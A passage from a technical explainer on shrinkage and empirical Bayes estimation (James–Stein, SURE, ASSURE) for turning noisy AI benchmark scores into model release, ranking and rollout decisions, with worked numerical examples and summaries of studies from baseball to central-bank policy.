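Treating the prior as extra questions gives nearly the same answer. A beta distribution (a standard prior for percentages) with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 6 points carries about as much information as 66 questions, 60% of them answered correctly. Adding those to the 168 correct answers out of 233 gives 207.6 out of 299, or 69.4%. Hariri and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior, which extends this method to tests with partial credit. They report that their method reaches a stable ranking with fewer samples than pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They ran it on four sets of competition mathematics problems, but checked it against known true scores only in simulation.

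Shrinkage accepts some bias in return for less random error. If a model's true score is θ, the average squared error of its shrunk estimate is

w²σ² + (1 − w)²(θ − m)²

The raw score has an average squared error of σ², or 9 in the example. Shrinkage has a lower error for true scores between 51% and 69%, a range that includes about 87% of the comparable group. For a model with a true score of 72%, its error is higher, at 11.5. Across the whole group, shrinkage reduces the average squared error by 20%, from 9 to 7.2.

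### Shrinkage after selection

The optimizer's curse makes the winner's observed score too high on average, but the winner's shrunk estimate is right on average, provided the prior is right. This is because the shrunk estimate for a score of 72% is the average true score of all models from the group that would score 72%. Learning that 72% was also the highest score in the batch adds nothing about that model's true score. So, over many batches,

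E[shrunk estimate of the winner] = E[true score of the winner]

Suppose a developer tests ten models from the comparable group. On average, the highest observed score is 70.3%, but the true score of the model that achieves it is 68.3%. Shrinking the 70.3% gives 60 + 0.8 × 10.3, which is also 68.3%. Shrinkage with equal standard errors never changes the ranking, so the developer picks the same model but has a lower estimate of its true score.

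The 2026 blog post *The optimizer's curse* is by a co-author of a little-noticed paper that came out a year after the one that named the curse. It notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, an extension of this model.

Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the Bayesian estimate needs no further correction for selection if each candidate is a new draw from the prior, as when a company tests many different product changes and launches the best. The estimate does need correcting if the company tests a single change repeatedly and counts only the successful tests. In the running example, a developer who tested one model five times and shrank only the best result would still overstate the model's true score by 2.8 points on average.

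### The James–Stein estimator

Developers rarely know m and τ. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published a formula that estimates the weight from the scores themselves. For k models with the same standard error and a target m chosen in advance, it is

estimateᵢ = m + (1 − (k − 2)σ²/S)(xᵢ − m), where S = Σ(xᵢ − m)²

It requires at least three scores. The factor in brackets estimates w. Under the normal model, observed scores vary around m with variance τ² + σ², and (k − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(τ² + σ²).

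If the target is also unknown, the average observed score x̄ takes its place. This uses up one more piece of information, so the formula needs at least four scores:

estimateᵢ = x̄ + (1 − (k − 3)σ²/S)(xᵢ − x̄), where S = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

If six models score 50, 54, 58, 62, 66 and 70, their average is 60 and S, the sum of squared deviations from that average, is 280. With a standard error of 3 points, the shrinkage factor is 1 − 3 × 9/280 = 0.904. With a standard error of 6 points, it is 1 − 3 × 36/280 = 0.614.

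| Observed score | Estimate with σ = 3 | Estimate with σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51.0 | 53.9 |
| 54 | 54.6 | 56.3 |
| 58 | 58.2 | 58.8 |
| 62 | 61.8 | 61.2 |
| 66 | 65.4 | 63.7 |
| 70 | 69.0 | 66.1 |

The factor can become negative when the test is very noisy. With 25 questions, the standard error is about 9.8 points and the factor is −0.03, which would put the weakest model slightly above the strongest. The standard fix is to replace a negative factor with zero, which gives every model the average score. This never increases the expected total error.

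### What the theorem guarantees

The James–Stein theorem assumes that the observed scores have independent normal errors with the same known variance. Under that assumption, the expected sum of squared errors, Σ(estimateᵢ − θᵢ)², is lower for the James–Stein estimates than for the raw scores, whatever fixed values the true scores θᵢ have. This holds for three or more scores if the target is chosen in advance, even if it is a bad guess, and for four or more if the target is the observed average.

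This result uses no prior, which is why it surprised statisticians. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) gives a lower limit on the reduction in expected total error. For the six models, the reduction depends on how spread out the true scores are. If all six have the same true score, shrinkage halves the expected total error. If their true scores are 50, 54, 58, 62, 66 and 70, shrinkage reduces it by at least about 4% when the standard error is 3 points and 14% when it is 6 points.

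The guarantee covers only the total squared error, so individual estimates can get worse. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, simulates ten quantities, one of them far from the rest. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of the nine ordinary quantities, but the outlier's average error nearly doubled, from 1.08 to 2.04. Efron and Morris warn that with k quantities, the expected squared error for a single one can be as much as k/4 times that of its raw score. A developer deciding about one unusually capable model could therefore be worse off even though the estimates improve overall.

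### The baseball test

Efron and Morris tested the method on 18 baseball players. They used the players' batting averages (hits divided by attempts) over their first 45 attempts in the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. Most players had hundreds of later attempts, so the later averages reasonably approximated the true values. Efron and Morris first rescaled the averages to give every player's random error a standard deviation of about 1. The shrinkage factor was 0.209, so each estimate kept only about a fifth of the player's deviation from the group average.

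The raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56, and the shrunk estimates had 5.01. Shrinkage came closer for 15 of the 18 players. Efron and Morris had included Roberto Clemente because they expected an extreme player to be a hard case. He batted .400 at first and .346 afterwards, and his shrunk estimate of .290 was slightly further from the later figure than his raw average was. Efron and Morris (1977) stress that with three or more players the method can be expected to beat separate averages whatever the players' true abilities.

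This is a small test on one season, and the conditions suited shrinkage because the noise was large compared with the differences between players. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, another textbook chapter, gives the expected total error under the normal model. It implies that shrinking toward the observed average removes, on average, this share of the raw error:

(1 − w)(1 − 3/k)

For the baseball players, the formula predicts a reduction in error of about 66%, and the actual reduction was 71%. In the running example, it predicts 17% with 20 comparable models and 10% with six. A developer with a 233-question test should expect a much smaller reduction than in the baseball example.

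The same chapter simulates 1,000 seasons, using partly artificial data with 90 attempts per player. Shrinkage increased the typical error for four of the 18 players, the ones with the two highest and two lowest true averages. Clemente's typical error rose from .049 to .077, and all 1,000 of his shrunk estimates were below his true average.

*Limited translation* reduces this problem by capping how far shrinkage can move an estimate. With a cap of one standard error, Clemente's typical error was .056. In the running example the cap is 3 points, so it affects only scores more than 15 points from the target. A model that scored 84% would have an estimate of 81% instead of 79.2%. According to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, this cap loses only about 10% of the total saving in the original baseball data.

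### Estimating the prior from the scores

James–Stein is an example of *empirical Bayes*, which estimates the prior from many comparable cases and then applies Bayes' rule to each one. The simplest way to estimate m is to average the observed scores. The variance of those scores overestimates τ² because it also includes the noise, so the developer subtracts σ². For the six models, the observed variance is 280/5 = 56. Subtracting 9 leaves 47, which gives estimates of 6.9 points for τ and 0.84 for w.

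The James–Stein factor for the same scores is 0.904, so it shrinks them less. Both methods divide by S, which is noisy when there are few models. Occasional small values of S raise the average shrinkage, and James–Stein corrects for this by using k − 3 instead of k − 1. With hundreds of models, the two factors are nearly the same.

The target can also differ between models. If scores rise with training compute, a developer can fit a line through the comparable models and shrink each score toward the line instead of toward the overall average. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives the formula for a single predictor, which has k − 4 in place of k − 3. The comparable models then don't have to be the same size, but the line has to predict well.

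Uncertainty about the prior should widen the interval around each estimate. The same chapter gives an approximate correction for the case where the target is known and only the spread comes from k other models. It adds

(2/(k − 2)) × [(1 − w)(x − m)]²

to the remaining variance. For the 72% model this raises the standard deviation from 2.7 to 2.8 points with 20 other models, and to 3.2 with six. With only six, the developer is less certain of the shrunk estimate than the raw standard error of 3 points would suggest.

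### Unequal standard errors

If developers have tested some models on more questions than others, each model needs its own weight, wᵢ = τ²/(τ² + σᵢ²). Shrinkage can then change the ranking. Suppose one model scores 72% with a standard error of 3 points and another scores 74% on a short test with a standard error of 6. With the running example's prior, their estimates are 69.6% and 67.0%, so the model with the lower observed score ranks higher.

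Efron and Morris found large changes of this kind in data on toxoplasmosis, a parasitic disease, from 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate was 29% above the rate expected for its age mix, but with a standard error of 30 points. Shrinkage reduced its estimate to 3.5% above, which moved it from first place to twelfth. The second-place city was 21% above, with a standard error of about 4 points. Its estimate fell only to 19%, and it moved into first place.

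*PEBS* (2026) uses the same weights for the human raters whose judgements help train AI models. A rater who has judged only a few items gets an estimate close to the pooled one, and a rater with a long record mostly keeps their own.

Estimating m and τ also becomes harder, because a score from a short test gives less information about the group than a score from a long one. Developers usually give precise scores more weight when they calculate the average. They then choose τ so that the normal model accounts for the spread that the standard errors don't explain.

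### Stein's unbiased risk estimate

That approach assumes that a model's true score is unrelated to how thoroughly developers tested it. The assumption fails if, for instance, they give weaker models shorter tests. *Stein's unbiased risk estimate* offers a way to choose the amount of shrinkage without it. For any smooth rule that turns scores xᵢ into estimates eᵢ, the quantity

Σ(eᵢ − xᵢ)² − kσ² + 2σ² Σ ∂eᵢ/∂xᵢ

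equals the total squared error on average, although the true scores appear nowhere in it. The first term measures how far the estimates move from the data, and the last how strongly each estimate responds to its own score. A developer can calculate this quantity for many values of m and τ and keep the pair with the lowest result. The calculation still requires normal errors of known size, but no prior. With unequal standard errors, each model's own σᵢ² replaces σ².

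With few models, this search chooses a factor using a noisy risk estimate. For the six models with σ = 3, the risk estimate is 54 with no shrinkage and falls to 46.8 at the best fixed factor, 0.839. But the developer used the scores to find that factor, and treating it as a function of the scores when taking the derivatives raises the estimated error to 52.6. The James–Stein factor gives 51.4 when calculated the same way. Choosing the factor with the lowest risk estimate therefore works better for large collections of scores than for six.

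### Hierarchical models of AI evaluations

AI evaluations often have several levels, such as repeated attempts at a task, tasks within a subject, and subjects within a benchmark. A *hierarchical model* estimates a prior at each level and shrinks estimates toward that prior's mean, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. Suppose a model solves a task in four of five attempts, and its success rates on similar tasks average 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The raw rate for that task is 80%, but partial pooling gives about 58% because five attempts provide little evidence.

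Pooling helps more when the tasks are more alike. Pilditch points to the "jagged frontier" of AI ability, where a model does well at one task and fails at a similar-looking one. In the normal model, this unevenness makes τ large, so the estimates shrink little.

HiBayES, a framework for AI evaluations, fits hierarchical models to success counts and produces a full distribution for each quantity. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts HiBayES with Miller's clustered standard errors, which widen the interval around an estimate without changing the estimate. Pilditch reports that HiBayES has given better-calibrated uncertainty than conventional methods.

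*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) pools results across similar prompts. Its model groups prompts by meaning and assumes that every prompt in a group has the same success rate. The paper tests this method on four sets of adversarial prompts, running each set 25 times on each of two small language models. In cross-validation, the method's average error in predicting unseen results on individual prompts was 4% to 73% lower than that of simpler methods. This does not show that the overall score came closer to the truth. On one set, the method lowered the estimated overall success rate from 31% to about 26%, partly because it counts every group equally, regardless of size. The method also does not shrink the groups toward a common target, since each group has its own uniform prior.

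In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) use comparable models differently, to estimate where a new model ranks among them. They ran six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions, then used the new model's right and wrong answers to calculate the probability of each possible rank. A correct answer to a question that only the strongest models solve is stronger evidence of a high rank than a correct answer to an easy one. With 20 questions, the most likely rank had a probability of at least 65% for each of five new models. With ten or fewer, that probability could fall below 50%. They did not compare these probabilities with known true rankings, so the study does not show whether the probabilities are accurate.

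Partial pooling is also useful when a trial has too few successes to analyse each task separately. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of whether AI access helped novices with five laboratory tasks. Few participants finished each task, so the researchers pooled the results after the fact. For a typical task, they estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate by 1.42, and that a multiple above 2.62 was unlikely. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Even after pooling, the results were consistent with AI access making no difference or doubling the success rate.

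Some methods borrow information across tasks without assuming that the tasks are alike. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) combines human labels with automated scores and uses what the tasks have in common for more precise results. Its intervals remain valid even if the tasks have little in common, a guarantee that shrunk estimates lack for any single task.

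### Eight rounds of prompt changes

*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) applied empirical Bayes to Ash, a deployed mental-health support chatbot. The paper's system, also called SAGE, uses AI agents to analyse a chatbot's errors and rewrite its prompt, the standing instructions that govern its behaviour. In each of eight cycles, the researchers randomly assigned users to the current prompt or one of up to three new ones for about 48 hours, and measured how many came back the next day. They excluded prompts that did worse on safety or flattery, and promoted the one with the largest measured gain. In one cycle, no new prompt beat the current one.

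Multiplying the seven measured gains together gives an improvement of 29.4%. This is too high, because each cycle promoted whichever prompt looked best. To correct it, Zhu and colleagues fitted a prior to all 19 new prompts they had tested, including the losers. The average gain was 1.02%, with an estimated standard deviation of 1.88 points between the prompts' true effects. The average standard error was 3.05 points, so most of the variation between measured gains was noise. They then shrank each promoted gain with its own weight:

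| Cycle | Standard error | Weight | Measured gain | Shrunk gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.12 | 5.91% | 1.63% |
| 2 | 2.74 | 0.32 | 2.45% | 1.48% |
| 4 | 4.46 | 0.15 | 1.52% | 1.10% |
| 5 | 2.43 | 0.37 | 5.12% | 2.56% |
| 6 | 2.42 | 0.38 | 1.77% | 1.30% |
| 7 | 2.16 | 0.43 | 3.09% | 1.91% |
| 8 | 3.07 | 0.27 | 6.53% | 2.53% |

Cycle 1 had a larger measured gain than cycle 5 but a smaller shrunk gain, because its test was much noisier. The shrunk gains compound to a total gain of 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Shrinkage changed only this reported total, because Zhu and colleagues had already promoted the prompts on their raw gains.

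Zhu and colleagues compared the result with two other figures. A simulation of the selection process gave 11.1%, but it drew its true effects from the same fitted prior, so any error in that prior would also affect the simulation. In the company's records, next-day returns rose by 13.7% over the period. They do not treat this rise as confirmation, because the app was changing in other ways and there was no control group.

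The interval is also somewhat too narrow, as they acknowledge, because it treats the prior as known. The 19 noisy results determine the prior mean of 1.02% only to within about 0.8 points, and shrinking toward zero instead, with the same spread, would reduce the total to about 7.7%.

### A test against repeated experiments

Mudd and colleagues provide stronger evidence that shrinkage works on real data. They took 167 product experiments that Meta had run twice, and used the first run to estimate each effect and the second to check it. Ordinary shrinkage, with one prior for all the experiments, reduced the average absolute error by 12% compared with the raw estimates. A "hybrid" version, which gives each experiment its own prior spread so that unusually large effects shrink less, reduced it by 21%. The 90% intervals contained the repeated result 91% of the time with either kind of shrinkage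 and 92% with the raw estimates.

The second runs were also noisy, which added error to every method, so the improvement measured against the true effects was probably larger. These were tests of product changes, though, and the improvement on a benchmark would depend on the benchmark's noise and on how much the models differ.

Mudd and colleagues also simulated cases where the prior was wrong, for example because its mean was wrong or very large effects were more common than a normal curve implies. Hybrid shrinkage beat the raw estimates in every case they tried, while ordinary shrinkage did best when the prior was right. The simulations are their only direct evidence on priors with the wrong mean, since nobody knew the right prior for the real experiments.

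## When shrinkage changes a release decision and when it does not

Shrinkage changes a release decision only if the raw and shrunk scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, as they do for the 72% model, whose shrunk score is 69.6%. Even a large change in an estimate can leave the decision the same. In the mental-health chatbot trial, shrinkage more than halved the reported gain but changed none of the promotions.

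### The shifted bar

Suppose a false release and a false hold cost the same. The developer should then release any model that is more likely adequate than not, and under the normal model this means any model whose shrunk score reaches the threshold:

m + w(x − m) ≥ T

Subtracting m from both sides and dividing by w gives

x ≥ m + (T − m)/w

Since 1/w = 1 + σ²/τ², this is the same as

x ≥ T + (σ²/τ²)(T − m)

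In the running example, σ²/τ² is 9/36, or 0.25, and the threshold is 10 points above the average of comparable models, so the observed score needed to pass rises from 70% to 72.5%. Comparing the shrunk score with 70% leads to the same decision as comparing the unshrunk score with 72.5%. A developer should do only one of these, because comparing the shrunk score with 72.5% would correct twice and raise the required observed score to 75.6%.

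The bar moves further when the test is noisier, when comparable models are more alike, and when the threshold is further from their average. The bar would stay at 70% if comparable models averaged 70%, and fall to 68.8% if they averaged 75%.

Shrinkage raises the score needed to cross either kind of threshold, which makes a minimum-quality threshold stricter and a dangerous-capability threshold more lenient. The model that scored 72% now fails the quality test, but it passes the safety test because there is a 56% chance that its true score is below 70%. A developer who uses shrinkage in a safety test relies on the good record of comparable models to discount a worrying score, so the choice of those models matters a great deal.

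Raising the minimum-quality bar from 70% to 72.5% would leave most decisions unchanged, because only about 37 of 1,000 models from the comparable group would score between the two. With the bar at 70%, the developer would make about 45 mistakes, most of them false releases. At 72.5%, it would make about 33, of which 8 would be false releases and 25 false holds.

### The bar with a 5% tolerance

If a false release costs 19 times as much as a false hold, the developer can accept only a 5% chance that the true score is below the threshold. After the test, the uncertainty has a standard deviation of σ√w, or 2.7 points. The shrunk score therefore has to exceed 70% by 1.645 × 2.7 points. Converting this to an observed score means dividing by w again:

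x ≥ T + (σ²/τ²)(T − m) + 1.645σ/√w

The bar is 72.5 + 5.5, or about 78.0%. The prior makes the developer slightly more certain of the true score, but the margin still grows from 4.9 points to 5.5 because each extra point of observed score raises the estimate by only 0.8 points.

Longer tests bring the bars with and without the prior together:

| Questions | Equal costs, no prior | Equal costs, with prior | 5% tolerance, no prior | 5% tolerance, with prior |
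|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 79.9% | 94.0% |
| 233 | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.9% | 78.0% |
| 932 | 70.0% | 70.6% | 72.5% | 73.2% |
| 2,100 | 70.0% | 70.3% | 71.6% | 71.9% |

If the prior is right, a model that scores exactly at the 74.9% bar has a shrunk score of 71.9% and a 23% chance of being inadequate, instead of the intended 5%. Over 1,000 models, the mistakes at that bar would do as much harm as 63 false holds. A bar of 78.0% would reduce that total to 46. Releasing no models would produce about 48 false holds, because about 48 of the 1,000 are adequate. So a developer who ignores the prior would do worse than one who skipped the test and held every model. Even a developer who uses the prior gains little from the test, because so few models in this group are good enough to pass with confidence.

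For a dangerous capability, the developer subtracts the margin from 72.5% and clears a model at 67.0% or below, up from 65.1%. Out of 1,000 models, the higher cutoff would release about 3 dangerous ones without extra safeguards instead of 1, but needlessly restrict 104 safer ones instead of 177. If releasing a dangerous model this way counts as 19 times as bad as needlessly restricting a safer one, the higher cutoff reduces the total loss by about 18%.

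These bars apply when every false release is equally harmful. If harm instead grows with the shortfall, and each point of shortfall counts 19 times as much as a point of surplus, the minimum-quality bar rises from 73.4% to 76.3%.

### Effects on rankings

If all the scores have the same standard error and are shrunk toward the same target, their ranking does not change, so a developer who must release exactly one model picks the same one with or without shrinkage. Shrinkage can then change the decision only if the developer can also choose to release nothing.

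Shrinkage can reverse a ranking when standard errors are unequal. Suppose one model scores 78% on a short test with a standard error of 6 points, and another scores 76% on a long test with a standard error of 2. Shrinkage cuts the first model's 18-point lead over the group average by half, to give an estimate of 69.0%. It cuts the second model's 16-point lead by only a tenth, to give 74.4%. With a threshold of 70% and equal costs, the second model passes and the first fails. To pass, a model would need an observed score of 80.0% on the short test but only 71.1% on the long one.

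Shrinking two scores toward different group averages can also reverse their order, even when the noise is equal. A score of 72% from a group that averages 60% shrinks to 69.6%, while a score of 71% from a group that averages 70% shrinks only to 70.8%.

Following the shrunk ranking is the better policy on average, provided the prior is right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, gives a short proof. Let k be the option with the highest shrunk estimate and j the one with the highest raw estimate. Given the scores, the expected true value of any option is its shrunk estimate, so

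E[θₖ] − E[θⱼ] = E[estimateₖ − estimateⱼ] ≥ 0

The difference can't be negative, because k has the highest shrunk estimate by definition. With the scores of 78% and 76%, the developer who chooses the second model expects its true score to be 5.4 points higher than the first model's.

### Choosing the top tenth

A developer may have a quota instead of a threshold. For example, it may have enough expert testers to examine only a tenth of its candidate models, and want to choose the tenth with the highest true scores. In that case, the model with the higher shrunk score is not always the better choice.

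*Making the cut* (Henderson and Newton, 2015) examines how to rank large collections of measurements, such as the effects of thousands of genetic variants on diabetes. A list of the highest raw estimates contains too many noisy ones, because noise produces extreme values. Ranking by p-value, which measures the evidence that an effect exists at all, favours precise estimates instead. So does ranking by shrunk estimate, because shrinkage pulls every noisy estimate toward the middle, including those of units that really are exceptional.

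To get the largest expected overlap between the list and the true top tenth, Henderson and Newton rank each unit by the probability that it belongs there. In the running example, the top tenth of models have true scores above 67.7%. Consider two candidates:

| Observed score | Standard error | Shrunk score | Chance of being in the true top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.5% | 1 point | 67.3% | 35% |
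| 74.0% | 6 points | 67.0% | 43% |

The precisely measured model has the higher shrunk score, but given its test results it is very unlikely to be much better than 67.3%, while the less precisely measured one could easily be.

Under the normal model, their rule takes the same form as the shifted bar. If C is the true score that separates the top fraction from the rest, a model makes the list when

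x ≥ C + (σ²/τ²)(C − m) − uσ/√w

The length of the short list determines u. If every model has a standard error of 3 points, the last model to make the top tenth has a 38% chance of belonging there, and u is 0.30. A release with a 5% tolerance requires a 95% chance, so u is −1.645 and the margin is added. Noise therefore makes it harder for a model to get approval but can help a model get onto a short list.

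Henderson and Newton rank units without fixing the length of the list in advance. They calculate an *r-value* for each unit, which is the smallest top fraction whose list would include it. The r-value reduces the bias toward precisely measured units but does not remove it. The ranking methods nearly agree when the standard errors are similar, so a developer who gives every model the same test has little reason to choose among them.

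### Deciding how widely to deploy

Shrinkage changes the release decision more often when the decision has many levels. A developer may release a model to 5% of users, then 30%, then everyone, and any change in the estimate can change how many users get the model.

Suppose that each point of true score above 70% is worth one unit if all users get the model, and that supporting a rollout to a share a of users costs 5a² units. The net value is

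a(θ − 70) − 5a²

which is greatest at a = (θ − 70)/10. A model that scores 76% clears both the raw bar and the shifted bar at equal costs, so shrinkage makes no difference to a yes-or-no release. But the plug-in rule would give the model to 60% of users, while the shrunk score of 72.8% supports only 28%. The expected value of the smaller rollout is 0.39 units. The larger one has an expected value of −0.12, so it would be worse than not releasing the model.

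Squared error is the right measure of an estimate in this case because the value lost by using an estimate e is (e − θ)²/20, as long as the share stays between zero and 100%.

### Squared error and decision losses

A yes-or-no release decision depends only on which side of the bar the estimate falls. Suppose the bar is 70% and a model's true score is 73%. An estimate of 69.5% has a quarter of the squared error of an estimate of 80%, but it leads to wrongly holding the model back, while the estimate of 80% leads to correctly releasing it.

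The average squared error over a group of models can be equally misleading. It includes models whose decision was never in doubt, so lowering it does not guarantee better decisions. In the running example, shrinkage lowers the average but raises the expected squared error for every model with a true score above 70%. The decisions still improve, because the prior is right and the shifted bar accounts for how rare good models are.

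An example that the statistician Herbert Robbins published in 1951 shows what can go wrong. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Selection Decisions*, use it to compare methods of setting a bar, and it converts easily to the invented test. Suppose that 100 models in 1,000 have a true score of 73% and the other 900 have a true score of 67%. The threshold is 70% and the standard error is 3 points, as before. The average true score is 67.6% and the standard deviation is 1.8 points, so a developer who assumed a normal prior would set the bar at

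70 + (9/3.24)(70 − 67.6) = 76.7%

Shrinkage cuts the average squared error from 9 to 2.4. Now suppose each released model is worth its true score minus 70, so that a good one adds 3 points and a bad one subtracts 3:

| Bar | Good models released, out of 100 | Bad models released, out of 900 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.0%, the raw score | 84 | 143 | −176 |
| 76.7%, normal shrinkage | 11 | 1 | 31 |
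| 73.3%, the best bar | 46 | 16 | 90 |

Shrinkage is much better than the raw score, but it achieves only about a third of the possible value. The normal prior has the correct average and spread but the wrong shape. It treats a true score of 73%, which is three standard deviations above average, as extremely rare, when one model in ten has it. This error is easy to miss because shrinkage still greatly reduces squared error.

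### Setting the bar by its estimated value

Chen and colleagues propose choosing the bar by estimating how much value each possible bar would produce. Their method, ASSURE (for "almost SURE", after Stein's unbiased risk estimate), applies to *compound selection*, where someone has noisy estimates for many units and wants to select those whose true values exceed a cost T. Selecting a unit with true value θ is worth θ − T, and the aim is to choose the bar c that maximizes the average value over all units.

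The obvious estimate replaces each θ with its observed score and adds up x − T for the units above the bar. This estimate tends to be too high because units above the bar tend to have been lucky, an effect called the optimizer's curse. On the invented test, a model with a true score of 70% clears a bar of 70% half the time, and when it does, its score is 2.4 points too high on average. A developer who chose the bar to maximize this estimate would always choose 70%, because every model that scores above 70% appears to add value.

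ASSURE subtracts an estimate of that luck. It first replaces the sharp bar with a smooth curve F, which rises from about 0 to about 1 as the score passes c. For each unit it then calculates

(x − T)F(x − c) − σ²F′(x − c)

where F′ is the slope of F. The first part takes the score at face value. The second is largest for scores close to the bar, where luck is most likely to have decided the outcome. If the errors are normal, the average of this expression is exactly (θ − T) times the average of F(x − c), whatever θ is. Smoothing introduces a small bias because F is not quite a sharp bar. No reasonable estimator can remove the bias entirely, but the curve that Chen and colleagues recommend makes it tiny.

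One version of the method effectively splits the test without requiring the individual answers. It makes one copy of each score by adding random noise and another by subtracting a scaled amount of the same noise. The errors in the two copies are independent, so we can use the first to select units and the second to estimate their value, much as we would use a fresh set of questions.

With ASSURE, the developer estimates the value of every bar in a family and uses the one with the highest estimate. The family can be the shifted bars, with m and τ left free. The developer then uses the prior only to choose which bars to consider, and the chosen bar does nearly as well as the best in the family even if the prior is wrong. The shortfall shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of units, so the guarantee is of little use to a developer with 20 comparable models. The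 guarantee also depends on approximately normal errors and on a family that contains a good rule.

In a simulation with 1,500 units, the relationship between the average true value and the standard error had a sharp bump, but the rules assumed a straight line. Chen and colleagues scored the rules on a scale where using the raw scores was worth 0 and the best straight-line rule was worth 1. The recommended version of ASSURE reached 0.857, while ordinary plug-in shrinkage and shrinkage that minimised estimated squared error each reached only about 0.35. The squared-error version came closer to the true values overall but selected many units that should have failed. ASSURE's implied estimates were poor predictions, but they correctly located where the true values crossed the cost, and the decisions depended only on that.

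Results on real data are more mixed. Chen and colleagues used an experiment in which researchers sent fictitious job applications to 108 large American firms to measure how much less often each firm contacted Black applicants than white ones. The task was to select firms for investigation. In each of ten splits of the data, they set the selection threshold using three waves of applications and estimated the value of the resulting selections on the other two. Plug-in linear shrinkage achieved 39% less value than *nonparametric empirical Bayes*, which estimates the shape of the prior from the data instead of assuming a normal curve. With ASSURE, the same linear rules achieved 25% less.

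ASSURE therefore increased the value of the linear rules by about 23%, but a better model of the prior added more. That fits the two-type example, where the shape of the prior was also the problem. In another application, selecting neighbourhoods with good prospects for poor families, ASSURE clearly helped the simple models and made little difference to the flexible ones.

Chen and colleagues also applied ASSURE to 331 product experiments at Netflix. Companies often launch a change only if its measured effect is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. If launching costs nothing, ASSURE estimates that the best cutoff is close to zero. The conventional cutoff would make sense if each launch cost about twice the median measured effect. The data had been randomly rescaled to disguise them, so these figures show only that the convention can be far too strict when launching costs little.

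ASSURE's measure of value assumes that the harm of a false release grows with the shortfall. In Chen and colleagues' version, a point of shortfall also counts the same as a point of surplus. A developer who considers every false release equally bad, or who weights shortfall 19 times as heavily as surplus, would have to derive a different estimate.

### Three rules for setting interest rates

The comparisons so far are between thresholds. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, compare three complete decision rules in a problem where the action can take any value. In their problem, a central bank plans interest rates over eight quarters to keep inflation and economic output close to their targets, and its loss is the sum of the squared deviations from those targets. The bank has only noisy estimates of how the economy responds to interest rates.

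The plug-in rule calculates the best plan directly from the estimates. The James–Stein rule moves that plan part of the way toward keeping the current rate. The Bayes rule minimises the expected loss over the responses that the data and a prior make plausible, so it changes the rate less when the effect of a change is uncertain.

Kitagawa and Martinalli tested the rules on simulated data based on the American economy. They took 5,000 plausible sets of true responses and generated 400 noisy estimates from each. For every set, they divided the regret of the plug-in rule by the regret of each alternative, so a ratio of 2 means the alternative had half the regret. In one version of the problem, the bank chooses seven rates and surprises the public with a new one each quarter. In the other, it announces three future rates at the start.

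| Problem | Rule | Median regret ratio | Share of cases where it beats the plug-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rates | Bayes | 7.92 | over 99.9% |
| Seven rates | James–Stein, standard strength | 1.32 | 98.9% |
| Seven rates | James–Stein, weaker | 1.16 | 99.8% |
| Three rates | Bayes | 2.99 | 95.1% |
| Three rates | James–Stein, standard strength | 1.09 | 72.8% |
| Three rates | James–Stein, half strength | 1.14 | 95.9% |

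With seven rates, the standard James–Stein rule typically has about a quarter less regret than the plug-in rule, and the Bayes rule has about seven eighths less. With three rates, the standard James–Stein rule does worse than the plug-in rule in more than a quarter of cases.

Those failures do not contradict the James–Stein theorem, which assumes normal errors of known size and, here, a known loss function. The bank has to estimate both. Three is also the smallest number of dimensions for which the theorem holds, so there is little room for error. With k rates and shrinkage of strength t, the theoretical saving is proportional to

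t(2(k − 2) − t)

For three rates, this is 1 at the standard strength (t = 1) and 0.75 at half strength. The standard rule should therefore save a third more than the half-strength rule, but in the simulations it saved less and failed far more often. Kitagawa and Martinalli argue that the theorem extends to this problem, but their formal proof is still in progress. In their argument, the gains also appear only when the best plan is close to the reference plan.

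The large gains from the Bayes rule come mostly from avoiding extreme actions. When Kitagawa and Martinalli applied the rules to the American economy at the start of 2006, the last observed rate was 3.98%. In the version with quarterly surprises, the plug-in rule raised it to 15.2% by the second quarter and 16.2% by the seventh, because it relied on poorly estimated effects. The Bayes plan also set rates higher than the Federal Reserve did, but it was smoother and more moderate.

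The simulations somewhat favored the Bayes rule. Kitagawa and Martinalli drew the true responses from a distribution they had estimated from the real data, and the rule used a prior similar to the one behind that estimate. A bank with a poor prior would gain less. They also discarded simulated estimates for which at least one rule produced an extreme plan, about 1.1% with seven rates and none with three. This mostly helped the plug-in rule, although keeping those estimates would have reversed the ranking of the two rules in 31 of the 5,000 cases.

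### From interest rates to a release decision

When a developer shrinks the scores of 20 models, the James–Stein guarantee covers their total squared error, not how many of the 20 yes-or-no release decisions will be right.

The eightfold difference in regret does not apply here either, because a developer who can only release or hold a model has no extreme action to avoid. The result is more relevant to decisions with many levels, such as how far to extend a rollout.

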